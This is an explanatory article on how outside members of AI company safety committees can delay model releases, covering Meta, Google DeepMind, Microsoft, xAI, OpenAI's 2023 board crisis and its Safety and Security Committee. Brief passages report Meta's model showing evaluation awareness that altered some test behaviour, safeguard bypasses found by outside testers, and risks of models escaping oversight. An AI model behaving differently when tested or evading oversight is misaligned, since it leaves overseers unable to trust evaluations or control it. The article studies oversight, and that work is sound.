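# Outside members of AI company safety committees with power to delay model releases

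## Outside members, release decisions and the kinds of power involved

Most companies that build large AI models decide for themselves when to release them. OpenAI and Anthropic have given outside members a formal role in that decision or in choosing the people who make it. An outside member sits on an oversight body but is neither an executive nor an employee of the company. OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee, a board-level committee, has had the authority to hold back releases since September 2024. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, announced in 2023, is a group of trustees who elect most of the company's directors.

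### From training to release

A release makes a model available to customers or the public. It comes late in a model's development, when the company has usually already made many decisions about it. For example, Meta's *Muse Spark Safety & Preparedness Report*, dated April 2026, describes most of the Muse Spark model's path to release.

Developers save copies of a model, called checkpoints, during training. Meta's staff tested Muse Spark's checkpoints at regular intervals and then tested the candidates for launch. Some tests used a version without safety training, to find out what the model could do if it never refused. Its chemistry and biology results were high enough that the staff could not rule out that it would be of real help to someone building a weapon, and they classed the unprotected model as "high risk". They then added safeguards, including refusals on dangerous topics and systems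 to spot persistent misuse, and judged the remaining risk "moderate or lower", the level at which Meta's rules permit a release. Before the general launch, Meta also gave early checkpoints to a small percentage of its products' users, after a preliminary assessment and with the chemical and biological safeguards switched on.

Outsiders supplied findings, but the key decision-makers were Meta's Chief AI Officer and its Director of Alignment and Risk, who consulted the company's legal, policy, risk and compliance staff. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception and similar behaviour, found the highest rate of "evaluation awareness" it had observed. Evaluation awareness is a model's tendency to recognise that it is being tested, which makes good results harder to trust. Meta's own follow-up found an effect on behaviour in 3 of 20 evaluations, none of them about dangerous capabilities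 or the launch decision. A separate outside team found a handful of ways around the safeguards, and Meta fixed most of them before launch.

An outsider with real authority could have intervened when Meta chose to start or continue training, before its own staff began using the model, before the limited rollout, or before the general release. Developers already contemplate stopping their own training. Microsoft's *Frontier Governance Framework* (2026) commits the company to screening its most advanced models during pre-training (the long first phase of training), after pre-training, after the later phase that refines the model's behaviour, and again before deployment. The company promises to pause development if it finds a risk it cannot sufficiently reduce.

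The step that outsiders most easily miss is internal deployment, the use of a model by the company's own staff and systems, often before any release. Strangers cannot misuse a model that only employees can reach, but limiting access to employees does much less to reduce some other dangers. Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework* puts the chance of losing control of a model at about the same for every type of deployment, including internal use. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) makes a similar distinction. For misuse, someone inside Google must accept the remaining risk only before a model is deployed outside the company. For models that might escape oversight or greatly speed up AI research, the same approval must also come before "high-risk internal deployments", such as having the model automate research or build internal security infrastructure. Further development needs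 no such approval, though Google DeepMind sets security requirements for the weights. An outside body with authority only over releases could therefore be reviewing a model that the company had already used internally for months.

### Who has the final word at four other developers

Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and xAI, the maker of Grok, have all published frameworks that set conditions for release. Google's *Progress Report* (2026) also names the forum that approves Google DeepMind's models. xAI's current framework (2026) took effect on 30 June.

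| Developer | Final word on a release | Does an outsider share it? |
|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind | An unnamed "appropriate governance function"; the Launch Review forum approves model releases | No; outside experts and governments may inform the work |
| Meta | The Chief AI Officer or the Director of Alignment and Risk | No; the board oversees compliance in general |
| Microsoft | The executive officers responsible for AI governance, or their delegates | No; board oversight and internal audit apply in general |
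| xAI | No named person or body | No |

The entries differ in how easily anyone could hold a person responsible. Microsoft's is the clearest. The executives decide after receiving the test results and a written recommendation, which must argue that safeguards have reduced the risk to low or medium, that the benefits outweigh the remaining risk, and that customers can use the model securely. Meta names two people, but one passage lets either approve a deployment and another requires the Chief AI Officer's approval. xAI makes acceptable risk a precondition for public release and mentions a "final decision" based on overall judgment, without saying whose.

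The members of Google's AGI Futures Council come from Google's senior management and the board of its parent company, Alphabet. The council offers perspectives and recommendations on long-term questions but does not approve models. An outside review, *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, called the framework's new governance section "thin" and criticised its reliance on internal judgment. *AI Safety Index Summer 2026*, from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, found that the frameworks of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI sometimes lack "clear decision authority" and genuinely independent audits.

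Directors at these companies can still question or replace executives, as directors can anywhere, but the frameworks give them no vote on a particular model. Bills before the US Congress would give that decision to a regulator, but none was law in early December 2026. Stan (2026) describes one of them, a Senate draft, in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*. Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026) covers another, a House bill that would let the Department of Homeland Security order a shutdown in certain emergencies.

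### Why anyone wants outsiders there

The usual argument is that a company's managers gain from releasing a model early, because the company earns money once customers can use it. Much of the damage from a dangerous model, however, would fall on people who never dealt with the company. Economists call this kind of harm an externality. Anthropic made this argument about itself when it announced its trust in 2023. It said that customers, workers and suppliers can bargain for terms that reflect the harm a company causes them, but the general public has no contract to bargain over. It hoped the trust would give its leaders reason to test future models carefully, instead of putting "being the first to market above all other objectives".

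Competition adds to the pressure to release. A developer that waits while others release loses customers, and waiting may not make anyone safer, because the others' models are already out. This reasoning, called marginal risk analysis, treats a company's model as adding little to the risk that other developers' models already pose. Google DeepMind and Microsoft both allow for it. Google DeepMind considers what other public models can do and how well their makers protect them when it weighs the risk of misuse, and Microsoft considers how much a model adds to the tools people can already get.

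I think this argument has some merit, since withholding what anyone can download elsewhere protects few people. But every developer can make it at once by pointing at the others, and the managers who apply it stand to gain from deciding to release. Someone without a stake in the launch is better placed to ask whether the rival's model really is as capable.

One fair objection is that outside members know less about the models than the staff do, and learn most of what they know from the managers whose decisions they are checking. Another is that delay harms the people who would have used the model and, if a less careful rival takes the lead, perhaps safety. Anthropic held that public benefit and commercial success agree on most daily decisions, and it expected the trustees to stay out of ordinary commercial strategy and focus on extreme events. If that is right, the case for outsiders depends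 on a few rare decisions, and on whether the outsiders would recognise one in time. US Senator Adam Schiff wants the law to settle part of this. In *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands*, Schiff (2026) praised the idea of independent monitors inside AI companies who would evaluate and report risks, and argued that Congress had already failed once by leaving social media companies to regulate themselves.

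### Boards, committees and public benefit corporations

A corporation's board of directors chooses and supervises the chief executive, who runs the company. Stockholders elect the directors, can remove them, and can sue them for failing in their duties. Companies often pay directors in stock. Independent directors have no job at the company and no other significant tie to it, so the chief executive is not their boss, but stockholders can normally still elect and remove them.

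A board committee is a smaller group of directors that the full board assigns to a subject, such as audit or executive pay. Some committees only make recommendations, while others make decisions. OpenAI's committee was advisory before it gained authority over releases. The full board usually creates a committee and can change its remit or members, so a committee's independence from management is little evidence that it is independent of the rest of the board.

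A public benefit corporation is a for-profit company whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose alongside shareholders' returns. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation under Delaware law, and its stated purpose is to develop and maintain advanced AI responsibly so that humanity benefits in the long run. In practice, this legal form protects a director who votes to hold back a profitable model but has little effect on one who votes to release it. Anthropic has pointed out that the form allows directors to consider the public but does not make them answerable to it, because stockholders keep the rights to elect, remove and sue them. Anthropic added the trust to address this lack of accountability to the public.

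### Three kinds of power

Outside bodies hold some mixture of the following.

- The power to delay is authority to hold back a particular release until stated conditions are met. In OpenAI's *An update on our safety & security practices* (2024), the company gave its committee, "along with the full board", authority to delay a release until it has addressed safety concerns.
- The power to appoint is authority to choose or remove directors. Anthropic's trust has it, through a special class of stock that only the trust can hold.
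- The right to notice is a right to hear of a decision, with no right to block it. The same stock entitles the trust to notice of certain actions that could significantly alter the company.

These powers work in different ways, so delay is not simply the strongest of them. A power to delay applies to one model and can take effect at once, provided that the body knows about the model and is willing to argue with management about it. Much also depends on who judges whether the conditions have been met. The power to appoint directors is slower and less targeted. Trustees who dislike a planned release cannot stop it themselves. They would have to persuade the directors or replace them, and the directors would then have to overrule the managers. But an appointing body can influence directors without acting, because they know who can remove them. Anthropic was counting on this when it wrote that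 a majority of its board would be accountable to the trust as well as to stockholders.

On its own, notice is the weakest of the three powers. But the other two depend on it, since nobody can delay a release, or hold a director to account for one, without knowing about it.

### Seven questions for each case

Companies usually mention an oversight body's authority and distinguished members when they describe it. Whether the body could stop anything depends on more mundane details, which can be identified by asking seven questions.

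1. What can the body stop: training, internal deployment, release, or some combination? Authority over release alone leaves the company free to use the model itself.
2. What triggers its involvement? OpenAI promised its committee briefings on "major" model releases, and somebody has to decide which releases are major. Google DeepMind has the same problem with new versions of an existing model, which get a full assessment only if its staff judge that the capabilities have grown enough.
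3. What does it learn, and from whom? Company leadership briefs OpenAI's committee on safety evaluations. The committee also hears from the safety and security teams, which helps if those teams can speak freely.
4. How often does it meet? A body that meets every few months may find that several models have gone out since the last meeting.
5. Who can override it? Possible answers include the full board, the stockholders, or managers who go ahead anyway and accept the consequences.
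6. Has it ever used its power? A blank record is hard to read. The company may have fixed every problem before the outsiders needed to act, or the outsiders may never have learned of one.
7. How fast could it act? This depends on most of the other answers, and also on how often the company tests its models. Microsoft, for instance, commits to repeating its screening of models already in scope at least every six months. If capability jumped in the weeks after one round, an outside body that relied on those results could wait most of half a year to hear of it.

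## November 2023: OpenAI's board dismisses its chief executive

On Friday 17 November 2023, OpenAI's board dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman. By the following Tuesday Altman had his job back, and three of the four directors who had voted against him were leaving the board. The directors had used their power to appoint and remove the chief executive, not a power to delay releases, since no release was awaiting their approval. Still, few other episodes show as much about what happens when outside members confront the managers of a leading AI developer, partly because several of the people involved later testified under oath.

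They testified in a lawsuit by Elon Musk, who helped found OpenAI and left its board in 2018. Musk accused Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, of abandoning a charity's mission in order to enrich insiders. In May 2026 an advisory jury in Oakland sided with OpenAI, and the judge adopted its verdict and dismissed the claims, according to KTVU's *Federal jury verdict sides with OpenAI's Altman over Elon Musk*. The case concerned a charity's assets, so the verdict settled little about who had told the board what. Musk's lawyers presented the former directors' testimony to the jury, and had a strong incentive to choose the passages that hurt Altman most.

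### A board that investors could not remove

OpenAI began in 2015 as a non-profit with a mission to ensure that artificial general intelligence, meaning AI about as capable as people at most kinds of work, benefits all of humanity. In 2019, to raise billions of dollars for computing power, it created a for-profit company controlled by the non-profit's board. OpenAI (2019) explained that investors and staff could earn a capped return (100 times the investment for the first round), and anything above the cap belonged to the non-profit. They signed agreements that the mission came first, even if they lost their whole stake. Only a minority of directors could hold a financial stake, and those who did could not vote where investors' interests and the mission might conflict.

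By November 2023 the board had six members. Altman, Brockman and Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist, were co-founders who worked at the company. The three outside members were Adam D'Angelo, the chief executive of Quora; Tasha McCauley, a technology entrepreneur; and Helen Toner, of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology. OpenAI (2023) stated when it announced the dismissal that none of the three held equity. A majority of directors could add or remove members, and *Non-profit motives*, an article from that month, described the board as answerable only to itself. Microsoft, which invested $10 billion in 2023, had no seat.

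These outsiders formally had more security than ordinary independent directors, whom stockholders can vote out, but the chief executive had a good deal of influence over who sat on the board. Toner testified that Altman stalled when the directors tried to add an expert on AI safety, and that he generally proposed people from commercial start-ups instead. The extracts in Heath's *‘Sideshow’ concerns and billionaire dreams* also include Toner's account of April 2023, when Altman and Brockman suggested that D'Angelo should step down over a conflict of interest. D'Angelo had no conflict by the test the directors had agreed on. Toner thought the two men were looking for an excuse to remove him because he had started to oversee the company more actively.

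### What the outside directors knew about releases

The board controlled the company, so it could presumably have held back any release it knew about, but it did not always know. Toner testified that she learned of ChatGPT's launch in November 2022 from screenshots on Twitter, as Robertson, Lopatto and Field reported in *All of the updates from Elon Musk and Sam Altman’s battle*. She had told the same story in an interview two years before the trial, which Hetzner (2024) covered in *Former OpenAI board member reveals why Sam Altman was fired*. She said she was not surprised at the time because she was used to the board not being told things. Shivon Zilis, a director until 2023 with close personal ties to Musk, testified that the entire board had voiced "extreme concern" about the launch.

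The directors did see GPT-4 before its release, in a demonstration in the summer of 2022. Their complaint there was about safety approvals. OpenAI and Microsoft had set up a Deployment Safety Board, a joint panel separate from the board of directors, to review potentially risky models before users got them. In her deposition McCauley agreed that the following had contributed to the dismissal:

- Altman had assured the directors that the panel had approved three enhancements to GPT-4, an assurance they evidently came to distrust.
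- He had not disclosed that a test of GPT-4 had gone ahead in India without the panel's review.
- He had not told the board about ChatGPT before its release.
- He had claimed that the legal department saw no need for the panel to review GPT-4 Turbo, a later version of the model.

McCauley also agreed to two items unrelated to releases. One was the stalled search for a safety expert. The other was that Altman had, she said, misrepresented her as wanting Toner off the board.

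The GPT-4 Turbo claim is the most disputed of these. Mira Murati, then the chief technology officer, testified that what Altman told her about the legal department's view was false, as Peters reported in *Mira Murati tells the court that she couldn’t trust Sam Altman’s words*. Toner testified that the model came out in November 2023 without the panel's review and that Altman told the board it needed none, according to Local News Matters (2026). Sutskever had included the claim in a memo to the outside directors, but in the *Ilya Sutskever deposition transcript*, from October 2025, he conceded that he had heard it only from Murati. He had never asked the company lawyer concerned and did not know whether GPT-4 Turbo had gone through the panel. The evidence is fairly good that Murati believed Altman had misled her, but much weaker that anyone skipped a required review.

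David Schizer, a former dean of Columbia Law School whom Musk's lawyers paid as an expert, told the jury that a board could not accept a chief executive who released a model without a safety review and misled others about it, even if the model proved safe. The Mendocino Voice (2026) noted that he based this opinion on facts Musk's side asked him to assume.

### The five days

Sutskever had been considering Altman's removal for at least a year. He testified that he waited until most of the board was "not obviously friendly" with Altman, which happened after several directors left. When he took his concerns to the three outside directors, they asked for supporting screenshots. He sent them a 52-page memo, based largely on material from Murati, by disappearing email because he feared a leak. He did not send it to Altman because he thought Altman would find a way to make the discussions go away.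 In the memo, he named people who could confirm parts of it, but he did not speak to them and did not recall the directors discussing whether to do so.

On Thursday 16 November, Sutskever, D'Angelo, McCauley and Toner signed a document that dismissed Altman and made Murati interim chief executive. All four voted for it, according to Field's *Mira Murati’s deposition pulled back the curtain on Sam Altman’s ouster*. Altman and Brockman, the other two directors, took no part.

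On Friday the directors dismissed Altman by video call. They said publicly that he had not been "consistently candid" with them, but gave no examples. They also removed Brockman as chairman, expecting him to stay on as an employee, but he resigned the same day. SiliconANGLE's *AI coup* (2023) reported three more departures, including Jakub Pachocki, the director of research.

Over the weekend the company's executives told the directors that OpenAI would be destroyed if Altman did not return, and that its destruction could not be consistent with its mission. Sutskever recalled Toner answering that it could be. He also recalled a proposal for OpenAI to merge with its rival Anthropic, whose leaders would have taken over. Anthropic raised practical obstacles and the talks ended almost at once.

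On Sunday 19 November the directors repeated that they stood by their decision. Murati was by then working to bring Altman back, so they replaced her with Emmett Shear, a co-founder of the streaming service Twitch. Shear then threatened to resign unless the board gave him evidence of wrongdoing, according to *The CEO Is O̶u̶t̶ In*.

By Monday Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, had offered to hire Altman, Brockman and any OpenAI employee who wanted to join them. More than 750 of about 770 employees signed a letter threatening to accept his offer. Murati's name came first, and Sutskever signed too, four days after voting for the dismissal. He later said he changed sides because he thought the company would be destroyed.

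On Tuesday 21 November the board agreed to take Altman back. Toner, McCauley and Sutskever left the board. D'Angelo stayed, and Bret Taylor, a software executive, joined as chair along with Larry Summers, a former US Treasury secretary. Microsoft received a non-voting observer's seat. Altman did not rejoin the board until the following March. The employees' threat to leave had worked without their having to carry it out. Pachocki and others had already returned, and Altman told staff in a message that OpenAI published that the company had not lost a single employee or customer.

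### Was it about safety?

Jesse Fried, a professor at Harvard Law School, sees these events as a failed attempt to protect safety. He told Gioino (2026), in *Anthropic is about to sell a safety mission Wall Street can veto*, that the directors thought Altman could not be trusted to lead a safe OpenAI. Since Altman is still there and they are not, Fried thinks safety probably ended up worse off.

In December 2023, Taylor and Summers, acting as a special committee of the new board, hired the law firm WilmerHale to review the events around Altman's dismissal. Its lawyers conducted dozens of interviews and reviewed more than 30,000 documents. According to the summary that OpenAI published in March 2024, they found that the dismissal resulted from a loss of trust between the old board and Altman, not from concerns about product safety or security, the pace of development, or the company's finances.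 They also concluded that the directors had described their reasons accurately in the public statement and had acted within their broad discretion, although Altman's conduct did not oblige them to remove him. They criticised the directors for moving fast, warning no key stakeholders, holding no full inquiry and giving Altman no chance to respond.

The review warrants some caution. OpenAI released only this summary and kept the report private, according to OODA Loop's *Sam Altman rejoins OpenAI board of directors* (2024). Zilis testified that, in her view, the public never learned from the firm what had really happened. McCauley doubted that Taylor could be impartial, because Altman had earlier proposed him for the board. But Sutskever, who had less reason than most to flatter the new directors, said he knew of no reason to doubt the independence of Taylor or Summers.

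The two accounts conflict less than they seem to. Toner testified that a pattern of behaviour, not a single act, led to the dismissal. She cited a lack of honesty and resistance to oversight, which is close to what WilmerHale found. Murati said her own complaints about Altman were entirely about management. Neither woman described a board trying to keep a dangerous product off the market, and GPT-4 Turbo was already out. But four of the six incidents that McCauley confirmed concerned what the directors heard about releases or safety approvals, and she testified that they had real doubts about whether they could believe Altman. So WilmerHale seems to be right that no particular product drove the decision, but safety still mattered, since safety approvals were one of the main subjects on which the directors had stopped trusting him.

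### Why legal power was not enough

The directors kept their legal authority to the end. No investor or employee could remove them, and those who left did so by agreement. But the company they controlled could lose most of what made it valuable. Its researchers could resign, and Microsoft, which supplied much of its money and computing power, could use both to support a new team.

Employees who leave a start-up normally risk losing the value of their shares, which gives its board some protection against a walkout, but Microsoft's offer threatened to remove that risk. Brad Lightcap, OpenAI's chief operating officer, estimated in texts with Altman and Nadella that paying staff for their equity would cost $25 billion, or $29 billion with Sutskever's vested shares included. According to a court filing by Musk's lawyers, Microsoft also held rights to OpenAI's existing technology, excluding artificial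 general intelligence. Zilis recalled Nadella saying that Microsoft was "below them, above them, around them". A team that moved to Microsoft could probably have resumed much of its old work.

Microsoft's offer to hire OpenAI's staff weakened the directors' reason for holding out as well as their bargaining position. If they had held out, they would have controlled a nearly empty company while the same people built similar models at Microsoft, where no non-profit board could oversee them. Rosie Campbell, who worked on AI safety at OpenAI, testified that she signed the staff letter for roughly this reason, since she expected Microsoft to care less about safety. Toner's remark that the company's destruction could fit its mission makes some sense if destruction would have stopped the work, but Microsoft's offer meant that the work would probably have moved elsewhere.

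It is harder to judge from this one case how much the directors' own conduct caused their defeat. Sutskever called the process rushed and blamed the board's inexperience. He had not expected employees to feel strongly either way. Murati testified that the board had not followed a process people could trust. Toner responded that Murati had supplied much of the case against Altman but would not tell her own team so, when her support could have made the decision legitimate. The board might have kept enough staff to survive if it had published its evidence on the first day with Murati's support. But the directors kept their plans secret because they feared what Altman would do if warned, and the money and Microsoft's offer would have been there regardless.

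### What follows for delaying a single release

Delaying one model for a few weeks is far less disruptive than dismissing a chief executive. The chief executive stays, employees keep their equity, and the company can end the delay by fixing the fault. The threat by 750 people to leave over Altman's dismissal is therefore weak evidence that they would leave over a late product. If anything, the episode supports giving outsiders a narrower power than dismissal, as OpenAI did when it later authorised its Safety and Security Committee to delay releases.

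A power to delay releases would not have helped OpenAI's directors with ChatGPT, because they did not know it was coming. On GPT-4, they relied on the chief executive's word about the safety panel's approvals. McCauley testified that the whole non-profit structure depended on the leadership keeping the board informed. Holders of a power to delay need reports from someone other than the chief executive.

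Dismissal also remains the last resort if managers evade a delay or refuse to accept it, and OpenAI's managers and directors all know that the 2023 dismissal was reversed. An outside body would be in the weakest position if it tried to hold back a valuable model for many months while rivals sold something similar, since staff and investors would have more reason each month to side with management. A short delay over a specific test result would be much less risky, especially if the company's own safety staff thought the result was serious.

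## OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee

OpenAI's directors created the Safety and Security Committee in May 2024, six months after Altman returned as chief executive. At first it could only give advice, and Altman was one of its members. It now belongs to the OpenAI Foundation, the non-profit that controls the company, and OpenAI has made written commitments to the attorneys general of California and Delaware about the committee's powers.

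### From advice to authority, May to September 2024

OpenAI (2024) announced the committee on 28 May, shortly after it began training its next flagship model. Bret Taylor, the board's chair, led the committee. Altman, D'Angelo and Nicole Seligman, a former general counsel of Sony, also served on it, as did five employees: the heads of preparedness, safety systems, alignment science and security, and Jakub Pachocki, who had resigned over Altman's dismissal but returned and became chief scientist. Outside members therefore held three of the nine places. The committee had 90 days to examine OpenAI's safeguards and make recommendations to the full board.

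Two more outside members joined over the summer. Paul Nakasone, a retired general who had led US Cyber Command, joined in June. Zico Kolter, who heads the machine learning department at Carnegie Mellon University, followed in August, when OpenAI still listed Altman and Taylor as members.

On 16 September 2024 OpenAI published the results of the 90-day review and announced the committee's new membership. Altman, Taylor and the employees left, and Kolter became chair of a committee of four that also included D'Angelo, Nakasone and Seligman. OpenAI gave this smaller committee the power to delay releases, which it shared with the full board, and the job of approving a new framework of launch criteria. The committee had already reviewed the launch criteria and test results for o1, a model that OpenAI had trained to reason at length before answering.

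Altman, who had the most to gain from a launch, no longer helped review it. None of the four members worked for him, but all four still served with him on the board.

### What the attorneys general secured

In December 2024 OpenAI proposed to turn its business into a public benefit corporation that would run itself, while the non-profit did charitable work in fields such as health care and education. The non-profit would have had no more say over the business than any other minority shareholder, according to the *Statement on OpenAI’s Restructuring* (2025) by Not For Private Gain, a coalition of critics of the restructuring. The coalition's reports are advocacy, though they cite the legal documents closely. Under the December plan, a committee of the non-profit would have had little power over model releases.

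State attorneys general supervise charities in the United States. OpenAI came under Kathy Jennings of Delaware, where it is incorporated, and Rob Bonta of California, where it has its headquarters. Jennings opened a review in October 2024 and hired outside lawyers and a financial adviser. OpenAI dropped its first restructuring plan in 2025, and in October of that year both attorneys general agreed not to object to a revised one, in return for commitments. The non-profit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, controls the new company, OpenAI Group PBC, through special stock that gives it the sole right to appoint the company's directors. It also began with 26% of the company's ordinary equity, worth about $130 billion.

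OpenAI agreed to California's terms in a memorandum of understanding with the California Attorney General (2025). Delaware Attorney General Jennings issued a Statement of No Objection, and the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) lists the statement's main conditions.

| Subject | California agreement | Delaware conditions |
|---|---|---|
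| Halting a release | The committee can require safeguards "up to and including halting the release of models or AI systems" | Nearly identical wording |
| OpenAI's own thresholds | The committee can do so even where those thresholds would permit release | The same |
| Scope | Safety and security "processes and practices" in "model development and deployment", across OpenAI and the companies it controls | The same |
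| Approval | A contract between Foundation and company gives the committee "an effective approval right" over company actions on safety and security | The same right, by Not For Private Gain's account |
| Kolter's position | On the Foundation's board and not the company's, with a right to observe all company board and committee meetings | The same |
| Kolter's information | Whatever company directors regularly receive, plus anything else they receive on safety and security | The same |
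| Notice of changes | Advance notice of any material change to the committee's authority | Advance notice of significant changes in corporate governance |

The clause on thresholds frees the committee from the company's own rules. OpenAI had loosened those rules in April 2025. Fortune (2025) reported that the company would now consider releasing a model that posed a "critical risk" if a rival had already released a similar one, whereas it had previously ruled out releasing anything above "medium risk". Managers could use this kind of marginal risk analysis to argue for a release, and the committee could accept their reading of the rules and still refuse.

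The agreements also require OpenAI's directors to consider only the mission on safety and security issues, whereas directors of an ordinary public benefit corporation would weigh stockholders' returns too. The company's charter must include this rule, which also applies to the committee's decisions.

The committee's authority over training and internal deployment is less certain. Neither the California agreement nor Delaware's list mentions either by name. "Model development" ought to include training, and nothing limits "deployment" to customers, so the committee can very probably review both. Its power to stop them is more doubtful. The express power extends "up to and including" halting a release, which suggests that this is the strongest measure available. The approval right might reach further, since a decision to keep training a dangerous model seems to be a company action on safety.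 But as of September 2026, OpenAI had published neither the contract nor its interpretation of "safety and security".

### Whether the committee needs the full board

OpenAI has described the committee's power to delay releases in two ways. In September 2024, it said the committee held this power along with the full board. In a February 2025 update on its voluntary safety commitments, written for a summit in Paris, it said the committee "has the authority to delay a release" and did not mention the board (OpenAI, 2025).

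The California agreement indicates that the committee can act alone. Under it, the committee "has and will continue to have" the authority to halt a release, and it also holds the approval right. Neither power depends on a vote by the Foundation's board or the company's, so on the published wording, three or four outside members could stop a launch that every executive wanted.

Two documents could limit the committee's power to halt a release. One is a written consent dated 15 September 2024, the day before the public announcement, in which the Foundation's board set out the committee's powers. The other is the contract with the company, which sets out the approval right. OpenAI has published neither, so outsiders would not know if either let the full board reverse a halt.

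The full board can still influence the committee indirectly, because it can ordinarily change who sits on it. The California agreement requires notice of changes to the committee's authority but not to its membership, so appointing different people would be an easier way to get a more compliant committee than rewriting its powers. Bonta is entitled only to notice of a change in authority and cannot veto it, though he could argue in court that a serious cut would break the promise that the committee "will continue".

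### How a release reaches the committee

OpenAI's procedure for risky models comes from its *Preparedness Framework*, first published in 2023. The company adopted version 2 in April 2025, and that version still applied in early September 2026. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* and OpenAI's summary of the changes describe these steps:

1. Staff test the model for dangerous capabilities and write a report on them. A second report covers the safeguards and the evidence that they work.
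2. The Safety Advisory Group, a panel of OpenAI leaders from different parts of the company, reviews both reports, judges the remaining risk and recommends whether to deploy.
3. OpenAI's leadership accepts or rejects the recommendation.
4. The Safety and Security Committee oversees leadership's decisions.

In September 2024, OpenAI promised the committee briefings from leadership and contact with safety staff. The committee also receives regular reports on technical assessments and on how models behave after release. Kolter has referred in court to a "final review" by the committee, so it seems to review models late in development, after the company has spent most of the money and chosen at least a rough launch date.

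The Preparedness Framework has two thresholds, "High" and "Critical", in three areas: biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. OpenAI will not deploy a model that reaches High until safeguards have sufficiently reduced the risk. At Critical, it also requires safeguards during development, whether or not it plans to release the model. According to an outside analysis, *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a High rating in cybersecurity probably also triggers safeguards for large-scale internal deployment, in case the model acts against its developers' wishes.

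The same analysis pointed out that OpenAI had not yet worked out its response to a Critical rating. This became a practical problem in August 2026, when OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) disclosed preliminary evidence that Astra, a model in development, might meet the Critical threshold for cybersecurity. OpenAI slowed some of its training, and eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) reported that another version of the framework was on its way. Without a defined response, the framework gives the committee little help in reviewing decisions about Critical models, although the committee's power to act regardless of thresholds would still apply.

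In May 2026 OpenAI published a second document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, to satisfy California's AI safety law and the European Union's rules. It applies to models that the company has deployed externally, and to internal models only in some cases where the risk is that a model gets around human oversight. Not For Private Gain (2026) calls it a weaker version of the *Preparedness Framework*. California can fine OpenAI up to $1 million for each failure to follow the *Frontier Governance Framework*. The committee's evidence depends on the Safety Advisory Group's duty to judge thresholds and safeguards, which appears only in the *Preparedness Framework*.

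#### Staff and testers

Everyone known to prepare evidence for the committee works for OpenAI. Kolter told the jury in the Musk trial that about 200 people at the company worked on safety, according to Lopatto and Field's live notes. One team builds guardrails and runs evaluations, another applies the *Preparedness Framework*, and others train models to follow human values or write the rules for how models should behave. Contact with these teams is the committee's best protection against overly favourable briefings from management, but the staff's careers depend on the managers whose decisions the committee oversees.

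When OpenAI first set up the committee, it promised to consult outside experts too, including the former cybersecurity officials Rob Joyce and John Carlin. The committee's members are part-time. As of September 2026, Not For Private Gain had found no public evidence that the Foundation had any staff dedicated to overseeing the company. The Foundation had announced its first full-time hires only that March, mainly to run its grants, and it had no chief executive. During the Musk trial, a lawyer asked Taylor, who chairs both boards, whether the non-profit had staff for AI safety research, and he indicated that it did not. He said the company "does AI research and ensures safety" and called the non-profit a "grantmaking organization".

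The Foundation could change this without the company's permission. The California agreement requires the company to give the Foundation the staff, models and research tools it reasonably needs, free of charge. If the two disagree about what is reasonable, the Foundation's board decides. A few engineers who answered to Kolter and could rerun the company's evaluations would cost OpenAI almost nothing. There seems to be little reason for the committee not to have them, unless its members are satisfied with what they get from the company's teams.

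Kolter has a right to whatever information the company's directors receive. Such a right would not have given him advance notice of ChatGPT in 2022, because OpenAI's directors learned of it only after its release. The briefings on major releases fill part of this gap, provided that managers recognise a release as major.

### Members and their outside interests

OpenAI Foundation announced a fifth member in September 2026, Paul Christiano, who helped develop the standard method of training chatbots on people's ratings of their answers. Added to the four whom OpenAI named in 2024, he gives the committee these members:

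| Member | Background | Company's board | Outside interests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zico Kolter, chair | Professor at Carnegie Mellon University | Observer | University post |
| Adam D'Angelo | Chief executive of Quora, former technology chief of Facebook | Director | Quora's Poe service is a major OpenAI customer |
| Paul Nakasone | Retired general, former head of US Cyber Command | Director | None on Not For Private Gain's list |
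| Nicole Seligman | Former general counsel of Sony | Director | None on Not For Private Gain's list |
| Paul Christiano | Founder of the Alignment Research Center, a non-profit; led alignment research at OpenAI from 2017 to 2021 | Non-voting observer | Senior adviser at the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation |

Of the four directors who voted to dismiss Altman in 2023, only D'Angelo still has a seat, according to Inside Philanthropy. He also has the clearest conflict of interest, because his company sells access to OpenAI's models and presumably wants new ones promptly. Not For Private Gain counted commercial ties to OpenAI or its market for six of the Foundation's ten directors in early September 2026. D'Angelo was the only committee member among the six, so the committee has noticeably fewer such ties than the board that appoints it. The other five include Altman; Taylor,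 whose company Sierra builds chatbots on OpenAI's models; and Adebayo Ogunlesi, whose investment firm is a partner in a $30 billion fund for AI data centres.

Christiano also works at a government center that evaluates leading AI models. The Foundation says he will recuse himself there from anything to do with OpenAI and from all model evaluations. In his blog post *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* (2026), Christiano put the chance of a catastrophic and irreversible loss of control over AI at 4% within a year and 15% within three, stressing that these figures were subjective. He did not think the industry, including OpenAI, was on course to reduce that risk to an acceptable level. He added that joining the board did not mean he endorsed OpenAI's practices, and that outsiders should judge every developer by behaviour they can verify.

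His appointment also bears on a promise to the attorneys general that, by late October 2026, the Foundation would have a second director, besides Kolter, with no seat on the company's board. Axios' *OpenAI adds AI safety official to its board* (2026) reported that Christiano would join both boards, but according to the Foundation's notice he will be only an observer at the company. That arrangement would satisfy Delaware's condition. California's text calls for "at least one current NFP director" to serve only on the non-profit's board. Read strictly, this could mean someone who was already a director in 2025, but the purpose was clearly to have a second independent voice, which Christiano provides.

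With Christiano, the Foundation has eleven directors. Nine of them, all except him and Kolter, also direct the company.

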